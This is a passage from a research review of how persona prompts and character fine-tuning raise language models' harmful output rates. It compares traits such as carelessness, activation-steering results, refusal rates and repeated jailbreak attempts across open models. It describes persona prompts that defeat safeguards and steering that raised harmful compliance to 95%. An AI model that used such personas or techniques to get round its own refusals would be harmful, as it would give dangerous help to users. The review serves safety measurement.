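The most obviously malicious personas don't account for most of the increase either. The four Dark Triad personas make up 17% of the panel and account for between 24% (on Qwen3.5-9B) and 31% (on Llama) of the increase. On Llama, the careless persona and an anxious, impulsive one each have a larger effect than any Dark Triad persona.

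Errors in the default rate change these shares a little. If Llama's true default rate were 2% instead of 3.3%, the top five would account for 46% of the increase, and if it were 5%, they would account for 52%. Measuring the increases on an odds scale has a slightly larger effect, raising the top five's share to 54% on Llama and 47% on Gemma. Sampling error also inflates the top shares slightly, because personas whose rates are overestimated are more likely to rank among the top five.

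The way a persona is given to the model can make more difference than anything discussed above. Li and colleagues also ran every persona with five example exchanges added to the prompt, in which the character discusses harmless matters. On Gemma, this cut the average rate over personas from 31.6% to 2.8%. The default rate under this method was 1.2%, and 13 of the 24 personas fell below it. The top five personas account for slightly more than 100% of the net increase, because the decreases from those 13 outweigh the other increases. Among only the personas that raised the rate, the top five account for 77% of the increase.

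A few personas account for most of the increase on Gemma when the prompt contains examples, but the average increase is only 1.6 points, compared with 21 points for the system prompt alone. A default of 1.2% corresponds to four or five unsafe answers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the top five personas give 66% of the unsafe answers even if no default is subtracted. On the other models, the top five personas' shares with examples are 52% (Llama), 38% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 36% (Qwen3.5-27B), not far from their shares without examples. High concentration can therefore occur in a much safer system, because when a safeguard works against most personas, the few that still get through account for most of the remaining harm.

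For ChatGPT in 2023, only a rough estimate is possible because Deshpande and colleagues published average scores for few of their personas. If all seven of their unpleasant hand-written characters scored about 0.63, like the three with published averages, then those seven and the 15 dictators, together 24% of the panel, would account for about half of the rise in the toxicity score above the default. On the open models, the top quarter of personas account for 41% to 55% of the increase in harmful output. The similarity doesn't mean much, because toxicity scores and harmful output rates are different measures, but a handful of characters doesn't appear to have dominated the older panel either.

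### How the choice of panel changes the shares

A top-k share depends on which personas are tested as well as on the model. In the Llama panel, 12 of the 24 personas account for 85% of the increase. Suppose we add 76 personas that have no effect, such as a polite librarian who answers exactly as the default assistant would. The same 12 personas still account for 85% of the increase, but they are now 12% of the panel instead of half. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.47 to 0.88, even though the model has not changed.

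Shortening the list can instead make the increase look almost evenly spread. If we keep only the 13 strongest personas on Qwen3.5-9B, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.32 to 0.06. Splitting one kind of character into several personas also lowers concentration. For example, Machiavellianism and narcissism share a trait profile, and counting them as one persona would concentrate the increase in fewer names.

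The panel leaves out the worst characters, but they would not dominate the increase if we added them, because so many ordinary personas already have large effects. *The Assistant Axis* tested persona prompts written to defeat safeguards, and they produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona prompt, the same questions produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. If we add five personas that give harmful answers 90% of the time to the Llama panel, the top five of 29 account for 56% of the increase, up from 48% for the top five of 24. On Qwen3.5-27B, the top five's share rises from 36% to 42%.

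Adding harmless personas makes more difference, and they probably exist in large numbers. *The Assistant Axis* placed its 275 roles along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters, such as a consultant, from others, such as a ghost. The harmful output rate correlated moderately with a role's position (between 0.39 and 0.52), and roles at the assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers. A long list of everyday professions would therefore contain many personas with almost no effect, much like the 76 invented ones. Li and colleagues set traits to their extremes, so their panel has fewer such personas.

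Neither panel is a sample of the characters people use. To learn where its unsafe answers come from, a company would have to weight each persona's effect by the number of harmful requests that persona receives. A mildly unsafe but very popular character could contribute more unsafe answers than a villain hardly anyone talks to.

### Heavy tails in repeated attempts

Research on repeated attempts has a well-supported result about heavy tails. In earlier experiments, researchers gave models many tries at each maths problem, or made many attempts to get past a model's safeguards with each harmful request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why the average failure rate in these experiments fell as a power of the number of attempts, k. This was puzzling because, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability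 p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore faster than any power law.

This happens because p varies between tasks. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other ten have a 0.1% chance. After one attempt, about 91 tasks remain unsolved, and 11% of them are hard ones. After 50 attempts, about ten remain, and about 95% of them are hard ones. Each task follows its own exponential curve, but as k grows, the average increasingly reflects the harder tasks.

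A power law appears when the probabilities near zero have the right distribution. If the density of p near zero is approximately C·p^(b−1), and we replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk), which is accurate for small p, the average failure rate is

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero.

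They checked the explanation on stored results from 128 maths problems and from 159 harmful requests to several commercial and open models. On individual tasks, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the explanation predicts. For models whose average failure rate followed a power law, the distribution of success probabilities across tasks also had the predicted shape near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got past its safeguards on all 159 requests within the number of tries allowed, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

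Because p lies between 0 and 1, its distribution cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The unusual tasks are those with p close to zero. The expected number of attempts needed for a first success, 1/p, can have a heavy tail. If the density of p has the form above, 1/p does have one, because the chance that it exceeds t falls as t^(−b).

A common choice for the distribution of p is the beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, used it for the probability that a model fails a maths or coding task. If the failure probability f has density proportional to f^(α−1)(1 − f)^(β−1), the average chance of failing k times in a row falls as k^(−β) for large k. Levi fitted β at about 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. With β = 0.35, making ten times as many attempts reduces this chance to about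 45% of its previous value. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also uses a beta distribution, for harmful requests, and derives the same kind of power law.

A power law in the average is weaker evidence for this explanation than the probabilities for individual tasks, because Levi shows that a different model, in which repeated attempts at a task are correlated, fits the average curves about as well. Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements are more convincing because they include a curve for each task.

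This is only an analogy for personas, because the items in these studies are tasks or requests, and none of the studies compares characters. The tail is also at the opposite end of the distribution from the few bad personas in the claim. To test personas this way, we would repeat a harmful request k times under each one and average the chance that every answer is safe. This average would fall slowly as k grew if many personas almost never gave an unsafe answer, but that would not show whether a few dangerous personas cause most of the increase.

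If r is a persona's harmful output rate and attempts are independent, the chance of k unsafe answers in a row is r^k. The average of this chance over personas falls as a power law in k if enough personas have rates close to 100%. The highest rate that Li and colleagues measured with a system prompt is 53.3%, so their results for persona prompts give no reason to expect a power law.

### Data that could settle the question

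No published study appears to have fitted a distribution to the effects of personas that a model plays. The closest is *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for whether models encourage one-sided emotional attachment. It varied the user instead, with four simulated people aged 22 to 58. Differences between these users accounted for 3.1% of the random variance in the overall score, and differences between runs for 17.9%. The remaining 78.9% was unexplained. The standard deviation between users was still about a fifth of the unexplained standard deviation, above the study's threshold of 15%, set in advance, for calling it negligible. Four users are too few to show the shape of a distribution, and the usual statistical model for such differences assumes a bell curve, so it doesn't test for a heavy tail.

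A beta distribution, an obvious first choice for persona rates, fits those of Qwen3.5-9B poorly. The one with the same mean and variance as the model's 24 rates has parameters of about 2.5 and 7.5 and a single peak near 19%. It would put about five personas between 22% and 30%, but none fall there. A mixture of two groups looks more plausible. However, the gap could come from the choice of personas, and we picked that interval after seeing the rates.

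A proper test needs many more personas, drawn by a stated rule from a defined population, such as the characters on one platform. It also needs many answers per persona, because a persona with no unsafe answers to 380 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 0.8%, by the usual 95% bound. Sampling only one answer per request can also miss harmful output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times.

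The analysis should separate sampling error from real differences between personas, for example by treating each persona's count of unsafe answers as a binomial draw with its own underlying rate. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar method for tasks with no observed successes, fitting a distribution that puts the right share of tasks below the smallest rate the sample could detect instead of setting their success probabilities to zero. A study of personas could do the same for personas with no observed unsafe answers, then compare how well a beta distribution, a two-group mixture and a heavy-tailed distribution of odds predict the results for personas left out of the fit.

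*The Assistant Axis* has the existing data closest to this standard. It used ten different opening questions for every role, which gives 4,400 answers to harmful requests per role. That is enough to estimate fairly low rates, but the top 5% of the 275 roles is only about 14 roles. The standard estimator for a Pareto tail, applied to 14 values, gives the exponent with a standard error of about 27%. The roles also come from a list made to cover a wide range of characters, so a distribution fitted to them would describe that list rather than the characters people choose to talk to.

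## Why some personas raise harmful output more than others

No single property of a persona reliably predicts how much harmful output a model produces when playing it. The character's reputation, its personality traits and its distance from the default assistant each explain part of the variation. Whether the model accepts the role also matters, because it may refuse to play an openly evil character and so give no harmful answers.

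### The character's reputation

In a 2023 experiment on ChatGPT, Deshpande and colleagues compared each persona's toxicity score with a rating of how bad the person is, and found a correlation of 0.7. This suggests that a model behaves worse when it plays someone it would rate as bad, although the ratings came from a different model and can only approximate the ones ChatGPT would give.

A straight-line fit with a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance in toxicity (0.7² = 0.49). The correlation also doesn't show that the model's opinion of a persona causes the toxicity. A model learns about a dictator from texts that condemn him and texts that quote him, so it could pick up a bad opinion of him and a hostile way of talking at the same time. Testing characters with a bad reputation but good manners, such as a courteous fraudster, would help separate the two.

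Reputation can't explain why the effect depends on the task. A dictator's reputation is the same whether ChatGPT talks about a social group or finishes a sentence from the web, yet dictators scored only slightly above business people in the second task. Reputation also doesn't easily explain why Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers more often with the careless persona than with the psychopathic one, since few people would call carelessness the worse quality.

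### Personality traits

The ten single-trait personas of Li and colleagues allow a direct comparison of traits because each prompt describes the other four traits as average. The table gives each persona's harmful output rate on two models, whose default rates were 3.3% (Llama) and 10.7% (Gemma).

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B, high | Llama-3.1-8B, low | Gemma-3-27B, high | Gemma-3-27B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
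| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 19.3% | 42.0% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 20.8% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 23.0% | 14.5% |

Among single traits, conscientiousness makes the largest difference on Llama and Gemma. On the two Qwen models, low conscientiousness ranks second, slightly behind low agreeableness. In the wider panel, the nine personas with low conscientiousness also average higher, at 28% on Llama and 46% on Gemma, compared with 11% and 23% for the other fifteen.

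The prompt may raise harmful output more than others because it describes someone "negligent, impulsive, sloppy", who probably wouldn't stop to ask whether a request is harmful. Nobody has tested which of these words matter.

A trait's effect depends on the traits it is combined with, so adding up the effects of single traits predicts the rate for a combination poorly. One persona is careless, unkind and anxious. On Llama, those traits individually raise the rate by 38, 8 and 28 points, which would put the combination at about 77%. The measured rate is 16.6%, less than half the rate for carelessness alone. All eight personas that combine carelessness with other traits have lower rates on Llama than carelessness alone. On Gemma, the same method predicts 64% for the careless, unkind and anxious persona, but the measured rate is 43.9%.

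The wording of the prompts may explain part of the shortfall. A single-trait prompt has six adjectives for its trait, but the published combination prompts have only three per trait. For low conscientiousness, the narcissism prompt keeps "careless", "disorganized" and "inefficient" and drops the three words that sound most reckless. A combination prompt can therefore describe low conscientiousness more weakly than the single-trait prompt does.

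Calm authority is the hardest persona to explain by its traits. It combines three that look safe, yet it gave unsafe answers 47.8% of the time on Gemma. On all four models, its rate was about four to six times that of the organised and kind persona, which has the same profile without the low neuroticism. Low neuroticism alone can't be the cause, since the calm persona had the lowest rate of all 24 on both Qwen models.

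The unpublished prompt may describe a commanding manner that the trait profile leaves out. The "calm manipulator" score of 52.3% on Gemma is also hard to explain from its profile, which is open, extraverted and low in neuroticism, with nothing careless or unkind in it. Both names describe power over other people, which isn't one of the five traits.

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* ranks traits differently. It uses HEXACO, a personality model with five traits that roughly resemble the Big Five and a sixth called honesty-humility. People who score low on honesty-humility tend to flatter others to get what they want. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with a description of someone high or low in one trait. They then gave each model a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the models' answers moved in the intended direction.

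To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 1,199 sentence openings from the most difficult part of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective API. These are some of the average scores:

| Personality | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Low agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| High agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
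| Low conscientiousness | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Low honesty-humility | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Low agreeableness raised toxicity on every model, by 0.14 on average. Low conscientiousness raised it slightly on GPT-4o-mini and lowered it on the other two models. The researchers conclude that conscientiousness has the smallest effect of the six traits. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the difference in what they measured seems to matter more. Carelessness may make a model more likely to help with a harmful request, while unkindness makes it more likely to be rude.

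In 30 of the 36 combinations of a model and a personality, the toxicity score was lower than with no personality, whereas nearly every persona in the study by Li and colleagues raised the harmful output rate. One possible reason is that a model without a personality continues an abusive sentence in the same tone, while most characters would speak more mildly.

The low honesty-humility result doesn't fit the reputation explanation well either. A manipulative flatterer isn't a good person, but this persona's toxicity score fell on all three models because flattery replaced the abuse. With the milder sentence openings of another collection, BOLD, 86% to 94% of its continuations were clearly positive in sentiment, compared with 22% to 35% without a personality. Its toxicity scores on BOLD were slightly higher than those without a personality, so flattery lowers toxicity only when the model would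 otherwise continue something nasty.

### Distance from the default assistant

A character can also differ from the assistant in ways that a list of traits doesn't capture. *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026 by researchers including several at Anthropic, measures this difference using the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for every word or piece of a word. Similar kinds of text tend to produce similar activations, so we can treat each character as a point in a space and measure how far it is from the assistant.

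The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of a language model, they wrote a list of 275 roles and five system prompts for each. Each target model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, invited different answers from different characters. The researchers used another model to judge whether each answer expressed the role, and discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role. If a model sometimes played a role fully and sometimes only partly, the role could get two vectors.

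They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end, and theatrical or fantastical roles such as bard and ghost are at the other. The default assistant is only 3% of the range from one end of this direction, but much nearer the middle on the other main directions.

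The assistant axis itself is a simple difference between averages. If v₀ is the average activation of the default assistant and v̄ is the average of the vectors for fully played roles, the axis is

a = v₀ − v̄

and the position of a text with average activation h is its projection onto the axis, ⟨h, a⟩ / ‖a‖. A low value means that the model is far from its usual assistant character. The axis points in much the same direction as the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

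The position of a model's first answer in a role correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then gave harmful answers. A straight-line fit on position therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Sampling error can't explain much of the rest, because a rate based on 440 questions has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points.

Distance from the assistant is therefore a poor guide to how often an individual role produces harmful output. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant but have different rates. Similarity to the default assistant is a related measure, and narcissists and poets are both among the least similar roles on Gemma, though few people would expect them to be equally dangerous. Closeness is more informative, because a model near its default character is usually safe, while one far from it may or may not be.

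A second direction, the third principal component on Qwen, might help separate the angel from the demon. It has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. But the researchers label it only tentatively, and the third component differs across models.

There is also experimental evidence that the axis affects harmful output. The researchers set a minimum position on the axis, τ, and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the correction is

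h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

which leaves h unchanged if it is already above the minimum. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collection of answers, roughly where the default assistant's average lies. On persona prompts written to defeat safeguards, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama without reducing performance on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

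This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that distance makes one persona worse than another. The axis may partly capture the model's general tendency to give harmless answers, in which case pushing along it would make almost any persona safer. About 40% of the harmful answers also remained, though that share could differ for ordinary characters because the test used deliberately hostile prompts.

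The axis offers a partial explanation for why careless personas are dangerous. When the researchers repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at the assistant's end, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. A careless character is therefore probably further from the assistant than an organised one. But the same result makes the harm from calm authority even harder to explain, because a calm and conscientious character should be close to the assistant and safe. Measuring the activations under the calm authority prompt could show whether the model stays close to the assistant.

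### Villains that a model refuses to play

A persona prompt only has its full effect if the model adopts the character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B an openly evil persona, a named man who enjoys cruelty and wants to help people with threats, toxic content and sabotage. The model complied with none of the harmful requests. When asked what makes a meaningful life, it replied that it was a harmless assistant and would not play a sadist.

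The same model, Gemma, gave unsafe answers to 53.3% of requests with the psychopathic persona of Li and colleagues. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the requests were different. Without a persona, Gemma complied with none of the requests in a related test by Gilg and colleagues, but it gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of Li and colleagues' requests even with the default assistant prompt. Still, the contrast shows that the most evil description doesn't necessarily give the highest rate.

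The content of the prompts may explain the difference. The evil persona's prompt states that the character wants to cause harm, so it resembles the harmful requests that models are trained to decline. A list of personality adjectives describes a temperament without asking for anything harmful. Running both prompts on the same requests would test this explanation.

The evil persona prompt changed Gemma's choices and way of talking even though the model still refused to help with harm. When it had to choose which of two tasks to do, the persona favoured harmful ones, and its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. When the persona answered questions about itself, which gave it nothing to refuse, another model rated its answers 3.14 for evilness, on a scale where the default assistant scored about 1.

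Gilg and colleagues then added a direction to the model's activations, which they had found by training a simple predictor of which tasks the plain assistant prefers. With the evil persona, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. With the same intervention and no persona, compliance was 45%. The persona therefore had a large effect on harmful output once the intervention weakened the model's refusals, and a test of the unaltered model would have missed it.

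In experiments on other models by Deshpande and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT, Qwen and Ernie refused less often in unpleasant roles, while DeepSeek refused more often. Refusal might also explain why hostile traits sometimes lower the rate of harmful output on Llama. Making the careless persona also unkind cut its rate from 41.4% to 19.7% on Llama but left it at 42.0% on Gemma. The weaker description of carelessness in combination prompts could also lower the rate. Counting refusals under each persona would help to tell these explanations apart.

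### Loss of safety with harmless characters

Playing villains isn't the only source of harmful output. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beware of Your Po!* that training a pleasant character into a model often makes it less safe than the default. They fine-tuned (further trained) 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each on dialogue and facts for a different character. The paper uses Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to illustrate how a model can adopt a character's playful tone and help with something harmful.

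Before this training, the model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. Afterwards, the 95 copies refused 74.8% on average, with the largest drops among villains. In a comparison of individual characters, Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% and Gaston, the antagonist of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%.

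It is unclear which requests the figures for individual characters come from. The original model refused between 91.4% and 98.5% of requests, depending on which of Zhao and colleagues' three collections was used. Hawking's refusal rate is below all three of the original model's rates, so that copy became less safe, by between 2.5 and 9.6 points. Queen Catherine's is within the range, so that copy may be no less safe than the original. A refusal rate also differs from a harmful output rate, since an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless.

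Fine-tuning itself, rather than the character, may have caused Hawking's loss. Earlier research cited by Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. The best control would be a copy of the model trained on the same amount of ordinary dialogue with no character, but an experiment in the paper offers a partial substitute.

In that experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to protect the model by identifying risky training examples. They marked an example as risky if its response became more likely when an instruction to be unsafe was added to the system prompt describing the character. During training, they penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour on the marked examples. Refusals rose from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87.1% with this protection, averaged over ten characters and the three collections.

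But when they applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, refusals still rose to 82.9%, achieving about 70% of the full gain. Much of the lost safety therefore seems to come from a general drift away from the original model, and keeping the model close to the original on almost any of the examples reduces that drift. The character still matters a great deal, as the 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine shows. The share of risky examples broadly follows the same pattern, at 40% for Krueger and 27% for Catherine, but it doesn't predict the exact order. Of these characters, Hawking had the lowest share, at 20%, but refused less often than Catherine.

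The effect also depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning on the same ten characters cut AdvBench refusals by 22 points on Llama-3-8B, 11 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6 points on Gemma-2-9B.

Fine-tuning can't explain why a prompt with a harmless character also raises the rate. On Gemma, Li and colleagues' highly conscientious persona gave unsafe answers to 19.3% of requests, compared with 10.7% for the default. The wording of the prompts may contribute. The default prompt describes a helpful AI assistant, while the other published prompts begin with "You are a person", which removes the reminder that the speaker is an assistant, whatever traits the prompt adds. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agreeable persona uses the same opening and was slightly safer than the default on both Llama and Gemma.

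### How the effect depends on the kind of harm

A persona can have a large effect on one kind of harm and little or none on another. Statisticians call this an interaction, and whether there is one can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose a persona raises the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 6% for fraud and from 10% to 30% for hacking. The increases are 4 and 20 percentage points, but both rates triple, so there is an interaction only in percentage points. If the persona raises one kind of harm and lowers another, there is an interaction on either scale.

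Low honesty-humility gives an example of such a reversal. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* measures bias with 29,246 multiple-choice questions that mention two groups of people but don't give enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2b/m − 1)

where m is the number of answers other than "unknown" and b is the number of those that follow the stereotype. A score of 100% means that every answer follows the stereotype, and a negative score means that the answers tend to go against it. With low honesty-humility, the average score rose from 1.6% to 2.5% on GPT-4o-mini and from 1.5% to 2.7% on Llama-3.1-70B, while toxicity on the difficult sentence openings fell on both. These bias scores are low, but the flattering persona is worse than the default on one measure and better on the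 other.

Even within one type of harm, the effect can vary with the target. On Llama-3.1-70B, low agreeableness raised the bias score for disability from 6.0% to 15.9%, but the score for gender identity only from 2.3% to 3.6%. In the separate test with milder sentence openings, the same trait led to especially large increases in negativity and toxicity in the models' text about some groups, including Christianity, Hinduism and nationalism.

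Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. On Qwen2.5-72B, the low honesty-humility persona barely changed the average bias score, which went from −0.1% to −0.4%. But it made the model's answers more lopsided in opposite directions in two categories, with the score rising from 2.0% to 4.8% for nationality and falling from −6.2% to −12.4% for socioeconomic status.

For harmful requests, the evidence is less clear. Llama with the careless persona gave unsafe answers far more often to cybersecurity requests than to requests for biased content, but cybersecurity also had the highest average rate across personas and models. Some of that gap therefore comes from the requests. To show that a persona's effect depends on the subject area, researchers would need to subtract the default rate within each area and check whether the remaining increases differ by more than sampling error. With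 40 to 50 requests per area, a single rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 to 8 percentage points, so only large differences would stand out.

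## Whether persona effects hold across model families, versions and settings

Personas that make one model less safe usually make other models less safe too, but the worst personas often differ between models, and so does the amount by which personas increase harmful output. There is little evidence on whether persona effects persist from one version of a model to the next. The effect also depends on how the persona is applied. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of harmful requests when the system prompt described an organised and kind persona, and to 81.8% when researchers pushed the model's activations towards the same traits.

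### Persona rankings on four open models

Li and colleagues compared persona rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With system prompts, the correlation between any two of their four models ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

The table adds three figures calculated from the published rates for 24 personas. Two columns show how many personas a pair of models share in their top five and top twelve by rate. The last column gives the pair's rank correlation across the nine personas that are in the top twelve on all four models.

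| Pair of models | Rank correlation | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 12 | Rank correlation, nine risky personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 1 | 10 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 1 | 10 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.76 | 2 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 | 1 | 10 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.76 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |
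| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96 | 4 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Unrelated rankings, on average | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The riskier half of the panel is similar across models. Nine personas fall in it on every model. Eight of them have low conscientiousness, and the ninth is the calm manipulator. But the five riskiest personas usually have only one in common between two models from different families, which is the average overlap expected by chance.

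Two models' rankings can correlate highly over the whole list despite this disagreement at the top. Suppose the models agree on which 12 of 24 personas are riskier, but their orderings within each half are unrelated. The average rank is 6.5 in the riskier half and 18.5 in the safer half, each 6 places from the overall average of 12.5. The variance between the halves is then 6² = 36, and the total variance of the ranks 1 to 24 is (24² − 1)/12 ≈ 47.9. The expected correlation is 36/47.9, or about 0.75.

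The correlations between families are all close to this value, which is roughly what we would see if the models agreed only on which half each persona belongs in. The last column of the table also suggests this, since the order of the nine risky personas on one family is a poor predictor of their order on another. But with only nine personas, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction. Selecting only personas with high rates also tends to lower the correlation between families.

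The two Qwen models agree much more closely. Their 13 riskiest personas are the same 13, in a similar order.

Some personas rank very differently from one model to another. The unkind persona, which has low agreeableness and is otherwise average, ranks second on Qwen3.5-27B with 47.8% but 14th on Llama with 11.3%. The "chaotic risk-taker" persona (open, careless and extraverted) ranks second on Gemma with 52.5% and 11th on Llama with 18.4%. The anxious persona is in Llama's top five but ranks between 12th and 14th on the other three models.

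Sampling error explains some of the changes in the persona rankings, but not changes this large. On Qwen3.5-27B, the top five personas are within two percentage points of each other, and each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so repeating the experiment on the same model could easily produce a different top five.

Despite this disagreement, the worst personas for one model work fairly well for testing another, because many personas are nearly as bad as the worst one. Suppose a tester can run only five personas and uses the worst five from one of the other models. The four models give 12 pairings of source and target. In seven of them, the five personas include the target's worst one. In the other five pairings, the highest rate the tester finds is between 1 and 10 points too low. The largest miss comes from using Gemma's five on Llama, which finds a maximum of 31.3% when the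 true maximum is 41.4%.

The published correlations probably also overstate somewhat how closely the models would agree on ordinary characters. They seem to include the default assistant as a 25th persona, which raises the correlations because it ranks near the bottom on every model. Without it, the correlation between Llama and Gemma falls from 0.71 to about 0.66. The personas also range from very kind to psychopathic, which makes it easy for models to agree on the broad order. Personas that differed only mildly, such as a set of shop assistants, would probably give lower correlations. The same classifier also judged all four models, so if it tends to misclassify a certain persona's tone as harmful, that error would appear as agreement between models.

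### The size of the increase on different models

On average over the 24 personas, a system prompt raised the harmful output rate by 14 percentage points on Llama, 21 on Gemma, 22 on Qwen3.5-9B and 25 on Qwen3.5-27B. Some personas have a fairly stable effect across models, such as the careless persona, which adds 31 to 43 points on each. But the unkind persona adds 8 points on Llama and 10 on Gemma, compared with 38 and 44 on the two Qwen models, so a measurement on Llama would badly underestimate its effect on Qwen.

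The differences were larger in relative terms among the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested. The table shows which category of persona raised each model's toxicity score furthest above the default. The hand-written category combines the good, normal and unpleasant persons.

| Model | Largest average increase in toxicity score | Category with that increase | Usual effect of personas on refusals |
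|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | nearly 0.40 | Ancient dictators | Varies by persona |
| Ernie-4.5-Turbo | about 0.22 | Hand-written personas and male athletes | Fewer refusals |
| Qwen-Turbo | about 0.15 | Hand-written personas | Fewer refusals |
| Hunyuan-Standard | about 0.08 | Hand-written personas | Weak |

The largest increase in toxicity score on DeepSeek is about five times the largest on Hunyuan. The category with the largest increase also differs between the two models, and on Hunyuan several categories of political leader had no statistically significant effect. Toxicity scores can't be compared directly with the percentage points above, but they support the same conclusion about the size of the effect.

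Whether a persona makes a model refuse more or less often than it does without one depends on the model, even when the persona is pleasant. Asking Qwen for "a good person" reduced refusals more than asking for an unpleasant person did. On DeepSeek, good, normal and unpleasant personas all increased refusals. On Hunyuan, good and normal personas reduced refusals, while unpleasant ones increased them.

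Female personas refused more often than male ones wherever the difference was statistically significant, which was for four of the six kinds of request on Qwen, three each on DeepSeek and Hunyuan, and one on Ernie. The comparison does not isolate gender, because the dictators in the original panel are all men, and dictators were among the personas that refused least on Qwen.

Models may differ partly because they do not all adopt a persona equally well. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, measured whether five open models expressed the same persona consistently across surveys, essays, social media posts and short chats. For each persona, they labelled the traits that appeared in the answers and calculated the normalised entropy of the labels:

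E = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of answers with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. The entropy E is 0 if every answer shows the same trait and 1 if the labels are evenly split. When the researchers assigned a personality, the average entropy of its traits was 0.25 on Qwen-2.5 32B, 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.38 on Ministral-8B, so Qwen kept to the assigned personality most reliably of the three.

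Reusens and colleagues also found that models had trouble consistently expressing antagonism and low conscientiousness, which they attributed to a preference for socially desirable answers. A model that often drops a careless persona would probably give fewer unsafe answers in that role, but this link is a guess because they did not measure harmful output. It also can't explain everything, since the careless persona was the most harmful one on the same Llama model in the other study.

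### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has a chance to detect that a request is harmful, whatever persona it has been assigned. Li and colleagues tested this on two open models from the Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. They used ten of their personas, including the default assistant, with 160 harmful requests for each.

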